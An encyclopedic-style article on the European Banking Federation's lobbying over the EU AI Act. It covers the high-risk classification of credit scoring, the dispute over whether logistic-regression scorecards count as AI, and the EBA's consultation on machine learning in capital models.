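# The European Banking Federation and the EU AI Act

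## The federation, the AI Act and the 2020 White Paper response

The European Banking Federation (EBF) is a Brussels-based association of national banking associations. It represents banks before the institutions of the European Union, and since 2020 it has tried to shape how EU law treats artificial intelligence. The main law is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act classifies AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk", along with CV-sorting software and the safety components of surgical robots. Many of the EBF's requests concern whether AI used in lending belongs in that class and who should supervise it.

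### Who the EBF represents

The EBF was founded in 1960. In 2020 its members were 32 national associations, representing some 3,500 banks with about two million employees and more than €20 trillion in loans. By comparison, the European Banking Federation's *EBF Facts & Figures 2025* (2025) puts the number of credit institutions at 4,834 in 2024. Banks are represented in the EBF through their national associations. One of these, the French Banking Federation, or FBF (2026), has 317 institutions, 116 of them foreign banks. National associations also publish their own positions, which can differ from the EBF's, and the EBF's replies to the EU institutions sometimes attribute a concern to only "some members".

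The EU's Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations declare their own budgets and staff, gives a rough idea of the EBF's resources. LobbyFacts' *European Banking Federation*, a copy of the register entry as of February 2025, lists spending of €4 million to €4.5 million for 2022 and 20 lobbyists, equal to 11.6 full-time posts. The EBF says AI is one of the files it works on. LobbyFacts also lists 78 meetings since November 2014 with commissioners, members of their cabinets or directors-general. The digital euro, bank capital and sustainable finance come up repeatedly, but AI is not the stated subject of any meeting.

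That is weak evidence of how much the EBF lobbied on AI, since the list leaves out more junior officials and the EU's agencies. One of those agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA), writes detailed banking rules and guidelines. In its log of staff meetings, the EBA (2025) recorded a meeting with three EBF representatives on 16 July 2025 on the subject "AI Act". The spending figures also need caution. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) names the EBF among the finance lobbies that declare the highest spending, but calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data". In LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the biggest finance lobbies together declare €66.75 million a year. The largest budget it singles out is the Association for Financial Markets in Europe's, at €6 million.

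### Lending decisions and the high-risk rules

Before lending to a private person, a bank has to judge whether that person is likely to repay, which is called a creditworthiness assessment. The bank looks at income, existing debts, regular outgoings and past payment behaviour, and often adds a credit score, a single number that summarises the likelihood of repayment.

Many scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates the present interest in AI. It gives each fact about the borrower a weight, adds the weighted facts into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year:

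PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −3 gives a PD of about 4.7%. If a missed payment adds one point, *z* becomes −2 and the PD rises to about 11.9%. The bank can refuse applicants whose PD is above some cut-off, charge them more, or pass them to a loan officer. Newer machine-learning models also produce a PD, but they let many facts interact at once, which makes it harder to tell a rejected applicant which facts mattered.

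The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The law bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only under certain conditions, requires some transparency from a third group, and places almost no requirements on most systems. The Commission's example of a high-risk system is credit scoring that denies people the chance to get a loan. Point 5(b) of the Act's Annex III classifies AI used to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection.

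Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be suitably accurate and secure. Before it goes into use, the provider must check that it meets these requirements and enter it in an EU database. For credit scoring, the provider may do this check without an outside inspector.

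The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, keep the logs, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. For credit scoring, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. Lawmakers have since postponed these duties.

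Banks already follow many other laws. Capital rules require them to measure and control their risks, including the risk that a model is wrong, and supervisors must approve the internal models some banks use to calculate their capital. The Consumer Credit Directive and the Mortgage Credit Directive govern lending to individuals. The European Banking Federation's *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* described profiling as one way to meet the directives' aim of keeping borrowers out of excessive debt. The EBA's guidelines on loan origination add detail on how to grant and monitor loans. MiFID II covers investment advice, and a separate directive covers money laundering. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector and limits fully automated decisions.

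### The reply of June 2020

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020, fourteen months before the first draft law. The Commission wanted views on a possible framework that, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, would require high-risk applications to pass an assessment before reaching the market. An application would be high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector and the particular use was also likely to create significant risks. The Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples of these sectors.

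Banking was not among them. However, the Commission foresaw exceptions that would count as high-risk in any sector, which might include "specific applications affecting consumer rights". Credit scores could have qualified under that exception.

In the key points of its 2019 position paper, *AI in the banking industry*, the European Banking Federation (EBF) asked for a risk-based approach, the same rules across industries and countries, and regulation of activities instead of techniques. The EBF applied these general positions to an actual proposal in its reply of 13 June 2020 to the White Paper.

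The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Commission AI White Paper Consultation* (2020) starts from the law that banks already obey. Its example is a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments. Under MiFID II that is investment advice, so the bank has to check that a product suits the client, whether a person or a program gives the advice. Similarly, for risk control, the business unit, the risk and compliance staff, and the internal auditors each check a new product in turn, whatever technique it uses. The EBF concluded that AI "does not necessarily introduce another category of risk".

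The robo-adviser example supports the EBF's argument well because the existing duty protects the client directly. Capital rules support it less well because they exist to make sure that a bank survives its losses, and a model can predict losses well while treating some group of applicants unfairly. To address unfair treatment, the EBF had to rely on the GDPR and fundamental rights law, and it gave no example of either being used to catch a faulty model. It also did not mention credit scoring in this text. Its list of banks' uses of AI covers money-laundering checks, fraud, cyber threats, customer service and e-mail.

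The EBF's main request was for no new AI-specific legislation, which it said "is not required" given the existing rules. It said authorities could instead work together, with input from industry and civil society, to publish guidance on how those rules apply to particular uses of AI. The EBF wanted this guidance not to be too prescriptive, because the technology changes quickly.

As a fallback, the EBF argued that any law should cover only high-risk applications, and that "high-risk" should mean capable of causing serious harm to citizens, "e.g. by putting their lives at risk". Taken literally, this would exempt nearly everything a bank does, since decisions such as refusing a mortgage don't put lives at risk. The Commission counted a much wider range of uses as risky, including those with legal effects on a person or those that could cause significant material or immaterial damage. The EBF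 wanted any "immaterial harms" clearly defined, and it objected that the consumer-rights exception was too broad to give firms legal certainty.

The EBF wanted the rules to depend on the purpose for which a firm uses a system, not on the underlying technology. For the legal definition of AI, it suggested one based on the technology's "adaptive qualities", roughly its capacity to change with experience. It feared that the definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI would cover ordinary automation. The EBF had a seat on that group, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

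These two requests conflict. Two banks might score the same kind of applicant for the same kind of loan, one with a fixed formula and the other with a model that keeps learning. A rule based on purpose would treat both banks alike, but a definition based on adaptiveness would regulate only the second. The EBF did not address this conflict, and the status of simple formulas later became the main issue in the dispute over credit scoring.

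### Labels, training data and firms outside the list

For applications not classed as high-risk, the Commission had suggested a voluntary label for "trustworthy" AI. The EBF advised against it, arguing that customers would assume unlabelled products were untrustworthy and that market pressure would then make the label effectively compulsory. A label would also describe a system at one point in time, while the system might keep changing. A bank that bought AI from a supplier might be unable to get the information the label required, because the supplier treated it as intellectual property. Customers who saw no label could not tell whether the firm had failed the test or never applied. If the Commission went ahead anyway, the EBF wanted it to certify individual applications rather than whole firms. It thought research and public education would do more to build trust.

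The Commission was considering a duty to train AI systems on sufficiently representative data sets. The EBF accepted the aim, since broad data can reduce bias, but said that confirming representativeness with certainty is hard and may force a developer to collect more personal data. It gave gender as an example. To show that women are properly represented in a set of past loans, someone has to know which borrowers were women. The GDPR restricts the collection of data on some other traits, such as ethnic origin or health.

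The EBF proposed instead a duty to look for "clear indications" that the data are not representative and to correct any problems found. This duty is lighter and probably more workable, but a developer who has never recorded a trait will seldom see a clear indication that something is wrong with it. The EBF also opposed keeping all training data on record, which it considered a heavy burden and a likely breach of GDPR principles.

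The EBF asked for wider coverage on one point. If the law applied only in listed sectors, and banking were listed but retail were not, a retailer or technology platform could offer loans without the duties imposed on a bank. The EBF called this regulatory arbitrage and asked the Commission to use its any-sector exception to prevent it. It also wanted the rules to cover systems developed abroad when they are used to serve people in Europe. This request seems somewhat at odds with the EBF's complaint that the consumer-rights exception was too broad, but both are consistent with wanting the law to list few activities and bind everyone who performs them.

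### What the September reply added

In the summer of 2020 the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out the options before officials draft a law. The European Banking Federation replied on 10 September with its *EBF response to the European Commission Inception Impact Assessment* (2020). It preferred Option 1, guidance without new legislation, though its members wanted to know what the proposed self-reporting would involve. It rejected Option 2, a law creating the voluntary label, and disputed the Commission's view that a label would cost little. It would accept Option 3, binding rules, only if they were limited to high-risk applications. It also argued more strongly than in June that current regulation was "already sufficient" for the financial sector.

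Some points in the reply were new. Several members pointed out that when a bank builds a vendor's AI into its own service, only the vendor fully knows how the AI behaves at a given moment, so a law that regulates only the bank would target the wrong party. Some vendors are also so dominant that a failure at one of them could disrupt the wider market. The EBF asked the Commission to keep any reference to "strong artificial intelligence" or artificial consciousness out of the law, arguing that AI is a technical object and not an autonomous subject.

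The EBF also argued that it would be wrong to treat a well-validated machine-learning system as high-risk while a bad system of hand-written rules escapes that label. This is a strong argument against singling out AI at all, but it counts against the EBF's own definition, because a test of adaptiveness would exclude those same hand-written rules. The European Banking Federation's *AI inception impact assessment consultation* (2020), the public summary released a day later, stressed duplication and technological neutrality and did not mention the preference for Option 1.

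### The consumer organisation's answer

BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, replied to the White Paper on 12 June 2020, one day before the EBF. The two groups took opposite positions on whether a new law was needed. BEUC (2020) agreed that data protection and consumer law already apply to AI but considered the existing framework inadequate for the risks, partly because it is hard to see how an opaque system reached its result. It wanted new legislation covering all algorithmic systems, with basic transparency duties for every system and heavier duties as the potential harm grows. BEUC thought the main fault in the Commission's plan was that it limited the law to high-risk uses, which was the EBF's fallback position.

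The EBF and BEUC also disagreed about the definition of AI. BEUC, also a member of the High-Level Expert Group, recommended the definition that the EBF feared. It worried that a poor definition would let a company avoid the law by arguing that its product is not AI. It preferred the term "algorithmic decision-making", which covers both learning systems and fixed ones, provided that the output is used in a decision about somebody. This approach fits the idea of regulating by purpose better than the EBF's proposal did.

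BEUC wrote that lenders can build credit scores from non-financial data, such as where people live, what they browse and what they buy, and that decisions made this way are "largely unregulated while they are often discriminatory". "Largely unregulated" is too strong, given the GDPR and the credit directives. BEUC cited no lending case to support the claim of discrimination; its examples of biased systems came from facial recognition, welfare fraud detection and healthcare. In 2020, then, the two sides disagreed about whether existing law protected borrowers, and neither offered evidence from actual loan decisions.

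The EBF warned that strict oversight before launch would slow new products. BEUC wanted independent third parties to examine high-risk systems before launch, authorities to approve the riskiest, and as little self-assessment as possible. BEUC welcomed the data requirements that the EBF hoped to soften. It also wanted consumers to have the right to an explanation and the right to object, whereas the EBF asked only that disclosures be relevant and understandable.

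BEUC and the EBF agreed on some points. BEUC also thought the label unsuitable, partly for the EBF's reason that these systems keep changing, although it was willing to reconsider once binding rules existed. It called regulation by sector "confusing and unsuitable", and asked why the same biased decision should count differently in two industries. Both organisations wanted the rules to cover foreign developers.

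### The proposal of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding, AI-specific law, contrary to the EBF's first request. The proposal also went against the EBF on the threshold for high risk, which was not limited to danger to life. It put creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring on the high-risk list because these systems help decide who gets money, housing or a telephone contract and can repeat old patterns of discrimination. Its definition of AI covered statistical methods as well as machine learning and did not depend on adaptiveness. It required data sets to be representative, free of errors and complete, which went further than the wording the EBF had resisted. However, it let developers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect bias, which partly answered the EBF's objection.

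The Commission came closer to the EBF's other requests. It applied the heavy duties only to high-risk systems and replaced the voluntary label with voluntary codes of conduct. It also dropped the two-step test, which relied on a list of sectors, and listed uses instead. A lender outside banking would therefore face the same rules as a bank, with an exception for small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. The changes on labels and sectors are hard to credit to the EBF, since BEUC had also asked for both.

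By the autumn the EBF no longer argued in public that a law was unnecessary. In its statement *Proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules on AI Act* (28 September 2021), it welcomed the choice of financial authorities to enforce the Act against banks, repeated its warning about duplicated requirements, and asked for a more targeted definition of AI. On lending, it now asked only that the high-risk entry be limited to systems that evaluate a person's access to credit, leaving out AI used elsewhere in the credit process.

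## Credit scoring: which systems should count as high-risk

The EBF's 2021 request would have narrowed the high-risk entry on credit scoring without removing it. In January 2024 the EBF joined a request that traditional statistical formulas not count as AI, even when banks use them to decide who gets a loan. The Commission has since met most of the 2021 request, though only in draft guidance. Its guidance on which techniques count as AI is hard to apply to an ordinary scorecard.

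### Access to credit and the wider credit process

Banks use predictive models to pick the customers who receive a loan offer, estimate whether an applicant will repay, value the house that secures a mortgage, and warn staff that a borrower is running into trouble. In its September 2021 response, the European Banking Federation wanted the Act to cover only "systems used to evaluate the access to credit" and to leave out AI in "the wider credit process".

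This request would have clarified the entry more than changed it, since the Commission's proposal already referred only to evaluating creditworthiness and establishing a credit score. The distinction is also harder to draw than the EBF's wording suggests, because a bank can use one prediction for several purposes. For example, a bank might predict which borrowers will soon miss a payment so that it can set money aside for losses, which does not affect anyone's access to credit. But it could also restrict access by using the same prediction to refuse a borrower a higher credit limit.

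The EBF also asked for guidance on new uses that do not clearly fit the list. It wanted a more targeted definition of AI, partly because the definition would be the first in an EU regulation and other rules might later rely on it.

While some thought the proposal went too far on credit scores, Langenbucher (2021), in *A European regulation of credit scoring*, criticised the lack of standard EU rules for credit scoring agencies, such as Schufa in Germany, whose reports lenders use.

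### The joint statement of January 2024

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, but officials still had to finish the technical text. The following month, the European Banking Federation (EBF) and six other associations tried to influence that work with a joint statement, which the EBF published as *Understanding Credit Scoring*. The other six represent cooperative banks, savings banks, credit bureaus, consumer lenders, leasing companies and fintech firms. The EBF's web page dates the statement 16 January 2023, but this must be a mistake for 2024, since the page mentions the political agreement of "last December".

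The associations wrote that most credit scores come from "traditional and straightforward statistical techniques". They named logistic regression and decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Lenders have used such techniques under supervision for decades. The associations argued that the techniques should not be called AI when a lender uses them alone, because they follow fixed rules and do not keep learning. The techniques also have little autonomy, since programmers set their limits, and are generally transparent, whereas critics often describe AI models as black boxes.

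The associations wanted the EU to build this distinction into the law by amending Recital 6a of the European Parliament's version. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains the purpose of a law. Courts can use it to interpret the articles, but it imposes no duties of its own. Parliament had written that some simpler techniques "may also lead to legal gaps" that the Act needed to address. The associations proposed these changes to that sentence:

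| Part of the sentence | Parliament's wording | The associations' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques named | Knowledge-based approaches, Bayesian estimation, decision trees | The same, plus expert systems and regression analysis, "particularly linear and logistic regressions" |
| When they may leave a legal gap | "in particular when they are used in combination" with machine learning | "only when they are used in combination" with machine learning |

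The banking associations added regression to the list of techniques that create legal gaps, but their wording also includes the word "only". Under Parliament's wording, a simple technique could need regulating on its own, and its use alongside machine learning was just the clearest case. Under the associations' wording, a listed technique would need regulating only when combined with machine learning. Adding regression to the list would therefore exempt it when used alone.

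The change would have affected more than banking, because the definition of AI applies to the whole Act. An employer that ranks job applicants by logistic regression, for example, could have relied on the same recital. The associations did not discuss uses outside credit.

### A scorecard with two facts

A small invented scorecard makes these arguments easier to test. It uses a logistic regression, in which each applicant's total, *z*, is the log-odds of default. Every applicant starts at −3.5, a missed payment adds 1.2, and high debt adds 0.8. The bank refuses anyone whose probability of default (PD) is above 10%.

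| Applicant | Log-odds of default | PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −3.5 | 2.9% | Accept |
| High debt only | −2.7 | 6.3% | Accept |
| Missed payment only | −2.3 | 9.1% | Accept |
| Missed payment and high debt | −1.5 | 18.2% | Refuse |

This example supports the associations' point about transparency. The bank can tell the refused applicant exactly how much each fact counted, and that paying down the debt would lower the PD to 9.1%, which is low enough for a loan. A model in which hundreds of facts interact cannot be explained this simply. However, the applicant gets an explanation only if the bank chooses to give one or is required to.

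The argument from fixed rules is weaker. The bank applies the same weights to every applicant, but no person set the weight of 1.2. An analyst chose which facts to include, and a fitting procedure found the weights that best matched the bank's past loans. If the bank refits the scorecard on newer loans, the weight for high debt might rise from 0.8 to 1.4. An applicant with high debt alone would then have a PD of 10.9%, and the bank would refuse someone it used to accept. A bank can also train a complex machine-learning model once and freeze it, so the absence of continuous learning does not distinguish a scorecard from such a model.

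On autonomy, the associations are right that the scorecard cannot modify itself, but this has little to do with who makes the lending decision. The bank can automatically refuse applicants who fail the 10% cut-off or refer them to a loan officer, and it has the same choice with a machine-learning model.

The main objection to the associations' position is that the refused applicant goes without the loan whichever technique produced the 18.2% probability of default. If the missed payment is an error in the credit file, the correct probability is 6.3%, and the bank has turned away someone it meant to accept. Accurate data therefore matter as much for this two-fact formula as for a neural network. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because of consequences like this one and the danger of discrimination. Transparency makes a mistake easier to find and correct, which seems a good reason to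 lighten the duties but not to remove them.

The EBF's earlier positions support the objection. In 2020 it wanted rules to depend on purpose rather than technology. In September 2021 it invoked the principle of "same activity, same risks, same rules" when it asked for equal treatment of lenders in different industries. Under the 2024 proposal, however, the Act might bind only lenders that use machine learning.

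### The European Central Bank's condition

In a footnote, the associations cited the European Central Bank (ECB) for the view that creditworthiness models "are not risky" if they use only simple techniques, such as regression or decision trees, under human supervision. The ECB's position was narrower than that. The associations also cited an EBA report on models used to calculate capital.

The European Central Bank (2021), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave its opinion on the Commission's proposal on 29 December 2021. It said that the proposal's broad definition of AI would make the vast majority of credit scoring high-risk, including standard scorecards that use logistic regression. It suggested exempting models that use only linear regression, logistic regression or decision trees under human supervision, provided that their impact on the assessment of a person's creditworthiness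 "is minor".

The associations left out that last condition. In the scorecard above, the PD alone decides the outcome, so its impact is not minor and the ECB's exemption would not apply. The exemption might apply if the score were one small input to a loan officer's judgement. The ECB did not define "minor", so it is hard to know how many real scorecards would have qualified. The associations wrote that creditworthiness assessments "rely on credit scores", which suggests that many would not.

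The ECB also proposed an exemption, but its draft amendment still called these models AI systems and changed only point 5(b), so it would not have affected hiring or welfare. The ECB justified the exemption partly by its "technology-neutral approach", even though the exemption named three techniques. In the same opinion, it stressed that its own task is to keep banks sound, while market surveillance under the Act protects individuals. Its view is therefore better evidence about the risk that simple models pose to banks than about their fairness to applicants.

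### The final definition and the 2025 guidelines

Lawmakers did not adopt the associations' wording. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the final Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The central test is whether the system infers, and because of the word "may", a system that never changes after deployment can still be AI.

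Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". Neither the recital nor the article mentions regression. A scorecard is simple and traditional, but its weights come partly from data, so its rules are not defined solely by people.

Lawmakers kept creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring on the high-risk list, in point 5(b). They replaced the proposal's exception for small providers with one for fraud detection, and they did not add the exemption the ECB had suggested.

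The Commission addressed regression in its guidelines on the definition of AI. Before it published them, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, had asked it to exclude from the definition statistical methods that firms had "safely used for decades" (IIF, 2024). The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and issued the formal version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), on 29 July.

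The law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes a passage in which the Commission excluded systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". According to *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, the Commission reasoned that these systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use are one sign of this.

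The passage on logistic regression in the Commission's guidelines does not clearly exclude all systems based on it, although Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded them. Fitting a scorecard is an optimisation problem, since the procedure searches for the weights that best match past loans, but scoring an applicant with the finished card is a prediction about a person. A bank can therefore read the passage as excluding every use of logistic regression, while a critic can read it as excluding only software that helps with the optimisation.

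The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took the narrower reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression remains within the Act when an authority or firm uses it in decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for public assistance. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), expected firms to welcome the suggestion that regression could fall outside the Act, but found no "obvious underlying logic" in the choice of examples. The wording seems to favour the ICCL. The point about long use favours the banks, though a method's age is a poor guide to its effect on an applicant.

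The guidelines are not binding, so a bank that relies on them to keep its scorecard outside the Act takes a legal risk. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, still wants the Act itself to exclude linear and logistic regression, and calls the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty". This is not the EBF's position.

### The draft guidelines of 2026

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines for consultation on which AI systems are high-risk (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) covers lending and defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score as any representation of it, including a number, a ranking or a label. A system intended to evaluate creditworthiness or produce a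 credit score is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage, which is much like what the two-fact scorecard does.

The draft gives the EBF most of what it wanted in 2021 on the wider credit process. The Commission does not treat AI as high-risk if it selects customers for marketing offers, helps applicants fill in a form, handles complaints about a decision or values collateral. It also excludes systems that monitor existing loans solely for the bank's internal risk control, and models that only calculate capital. But it counts a higher credit limit as an essential service, so a model that assesses a borrower for one is high-risk. Credit agencies' scores are also high-risk when lenders use them to decide on loans, which partly answers Langenbucher's concern.

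The boundary between credit scoring and pricing is awkward. AI that only sets prices is outside point 5(b), even if it uses the result of a creditworthiness assessment. If a scorecard gives a probability of default of 6.3% and a separate AI system uses that figure to set the interest rate, only the scorecard can be high-risk. If one integrated system does both, the whole system is high-risk. Banks therefore have some reason to keep the two separate, even though a high enough interest rate can make a loan unaffordable for an applicant.

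The Commission also treated mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not holiday loans or premium credit cards. To use this exception, a provider must show that its system serves only non-essential products, so a bank with one scorecard for all its personal loans would not qualify. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) predicts that some will think it too broad to include mortgages and general consumer lending.

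The Act has a general exemption for listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but it is unlikely to cover credit scoring. As DLA Piper notes, the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a credit score is a standard example of profiling.

None of this settles the dispute about technique. The Commission's examples all begin with "an AI system", and it referred providers back to the 2025 guidelines for what counts as one. DLA Piper thinks financial firms often find this earlier step harder than deciding whether a system is high-risk. A bank could accept that its scorecard performs a high-risk task and still argue that the Act does not apply, because the scorecard is not AI.

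Many existing scorecards may also be exempt because, under the draft, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply need not comply unless the bank significantly changes their design. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed date for deployers' checks. It is unclear whether refitting a scorecard's weights would count as a significant change. For scorecards inside approved capital models, the Commission pointed to the existing banking rules on material changes.

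The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. In September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable and that even the final version will not be binding.

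The EBF does not appear to have published a reply. In late July, the recent items on its media page included replies on money laundering and sustainability reporting, but none on these guidelines. It may have answered the Commission's survey without publishing its answers. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a separate body, published its response, *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), on the day the consultation closed.

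### Finance Watch's case for a longer list

By contrast, Finance Watch, a Brussels NGO that campaigns on financial regulation, wanted more systems to count as high-risk. In July 2025 it published *Protecting EU Consumers in the Age of AI-Driven Retail Finance*. According to MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), it recommended that the EU classify AI used to provide "all retail financial services" as high-risk. It also wanted extra rules for risks specific to finance and harmonised liability rules for AI. A summary by ABBL also lists clearer rules on the use of data and stronger rights to human intervention among the recommendations.

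Norwood (2026), presenting Finance Watch's position, argued that existing law leaves gaps: the GDPR does not specify which data are relevant to each financial use, the financial legislation dates from before firms widely used AI, and the EU has no harmonised liability rules designed for AI. The point about data is a good one, because the GDPR requires a lender to collect only the data it needs but leaves open whether that includes, for example, an applicant's shopping history. The point about older financial legislation is partly out of date, because the EU revised the Consumer Credit Directive in 2023 and gave borrowers a right to human intervention in automated creditworthiness assessments.

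In a separate submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Finance Watch warned that customers and regulators may struggle to detect errors and bias if nobody can adequately explain an AI credit assessment. This is a strong argument for strict duties on opaque models, but it applies much less to a scorecard that uses only two facts. Finance Watch's view on the value of transparency is therefore closer to the banks' view than its recommendations suggest.

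Under the Commission's 2026 draft, AI that only sets the interest rate on a loan is not high-risk, and neither is AI that prices car or home insurance. These exclusions support Finance Watch's case, since a borrower who pays far too much because of a faulty pricing model has suffered a real loss. But "all retail financial services" would also cover a chatbot that explains the terms on an application form, and it is hard to see why that needs the same risk management and documentation as a system that refuses people mortgages. Adding systems that set prices for individual customers would close the clearest gap at a much lower cost.

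## Machine learning in capital models: the European Banking Authority's consultation

Banks also use statistical models to work out how much capital they must hold. In November 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked the industry whether these models should use machine learning. Several national banking associations replied, but the EBF did not. It discussed AI in capital models in May 2026, in its reply to a different EBA consultation, mainly to argue that logistic regression is not AI.

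### What an IRB model calculates

An internal ratings-based (IRB) model is a bank's own model, approved by its supervisor, for estimating losses on its loans. The calculation combines the probability of default (PD), the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and the amount owed at that point. For a €10,000 loan with a PD of 2% and a 40% loss on default, the expected loss is:

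0.02 × 0.40 × €10,000 = €80

A bank with 10,000 such loans expects 200 defaults a year and losses of €800,000, which it can cover through interest rates and provisions. Capital covers losses beyond that. If 5% of the borrowers default in a recession, the bank loses €2 million, and capital has to absorb the extra €1.2 million.

The capital requirement rises with the PD, so a bank gains from a model that produces low PDs. If the true PD is 2% and the model gives 1%, the bank holds too little capital, and nobody may notice until a recession. A supervisor therefore wants to know why a model rates borrowers as it does. The reasons are easy to see in a short scorecard. With a model that has thousands of parameters, the supervisor can check past predictions but may struggle to tell whether the patterns behind them will last.

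Banks estimate probabilities of default (PDs) in two steps. In the first, which the EBA calls risk differentiation, they sort borrowers into grades by risk. In the second, called risk quantification, they give each grade a PD based on its long-run average default rate.

### The discussion paper of November 2021

In its discussion paper, the EBA (2021) observed that IRB models had barely changed in 15 to 20 years, although banks already used machine learning to approve loans. Citing surveys by the Institute of International Finance, the EBA noted that banks had moved machine learning away from regulated areas and towards work such as credit monitoring and debt collection. The banks seem to have expected supervisors to reject it.

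The EBA first defined machine learning broadly, as a process that learns from existing data to predict future outcomes, and gave linear regression as a simple example. For the rest of the paper it narrowed the term to models that have many parameters, need a lot of data and can capture non-linear relations. It acknowledged that no clear line separates simple models from advanced ones. A decision tree with two levels of questions can give at most four different predictions, using up to three variables. With ten levels, it can give up to 1,024 predictions, using up to 1,023 variables.

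The EBA's main concern was interpretability. Capital rules require plausible and intuitive estimates, and require staff to complement a statistical model with their own judgement. A loan officer cannot sensibly override a rating without knowing what the model has already taken into account. Senior managers must also approve the main features of the rating system, so they need a general understanding of how it works.

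Another obstacle was overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of the loans used to build it and then predicts new ones badly. The EBA wanted banks to test each model on other borrowers and on later periods. Banks also need at least five years of history to estimate a probability of default, and newer data sources may not go back that far. The staff who validate a model have to challenge settings that its developers chose before training, such as the depth of a decision tree, and many would need new skills to do so.

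The EBA also saw benefits in machine learning, which could rank borrowers more accurately, find relevant facts that analysts had missed, clean data and help value collateral. Banks could also use it to build "challenger" models, which they compare with the approved model to find its weaknesses. This use is the easiest to accept, because a bad challenger wastes staff time but does not change the bank's capital.

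Instead of listing acceptable techniques, the EBA proposed principles. Banks should:

- avoid complexity that does not significantly improve predictions, and prefer conventional data where they predict as well;
- measure the effect of each variable and check that it makes economic sense;
- explain the model's main drivers in a simple document for everyone who uses it;
- keep the parameters generally stable, and compare each update with the last approved version so that small changes do not add up unnoticed.

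These are sensible, but a bank can't tell from them how large an improvement would justify a neural network, or how much explanation would satisfy its supervisor.

### Who replied

The EBA's consultation page, *Discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2021), lists 11 public replies, none from the EBF. The EBA's follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), counts 14 replies, including eight from associations and three that were confidential. The public list includes eight associations, so the confidential replies must have come from individual firms, not the EBF.

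The French, Spanish and German banking associations replied on their own behalf, not the EBF's. In its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, the French association (FBF) reported that its members used no sophisticated machine learning in IRB models, though some used "simpler models (e.g., logistic regression)". Members found advanced models hard to interpret and implement, and did not know whether the regulator would accept them. One member was considering a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for a task where regression had performed poorly. Outside capital models, members were already using machine learning to score loan applicants or planning to do so.

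The EBA published another *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* without naming the sender, but its place in the list suggests that it came from the German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC), the joint body of Germany's banking associations. The response also reported little use of complex models, partly because regression already predicted defaults very well where banks had plenty of similar loans. Neural networks and random forests had brought only limited gains. The response said that it was too early for the EBA to formulate principles and that the existing rules and approval process were sufficient.

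In its summary of its position, the GBIC argued that machine-learning algorithms are not inherently more complex than traditional methods and that everything depends on the application. This is hard to reconcile with the unsigned reply, which describes the logic of such models as "much more complicated" than that of logistic regression.

Savings banks were more enthusiastic. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group (ESBG) said in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that some of its members already used machine learning in IRB models. One technique was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small models, each correcting the errors of those before it.

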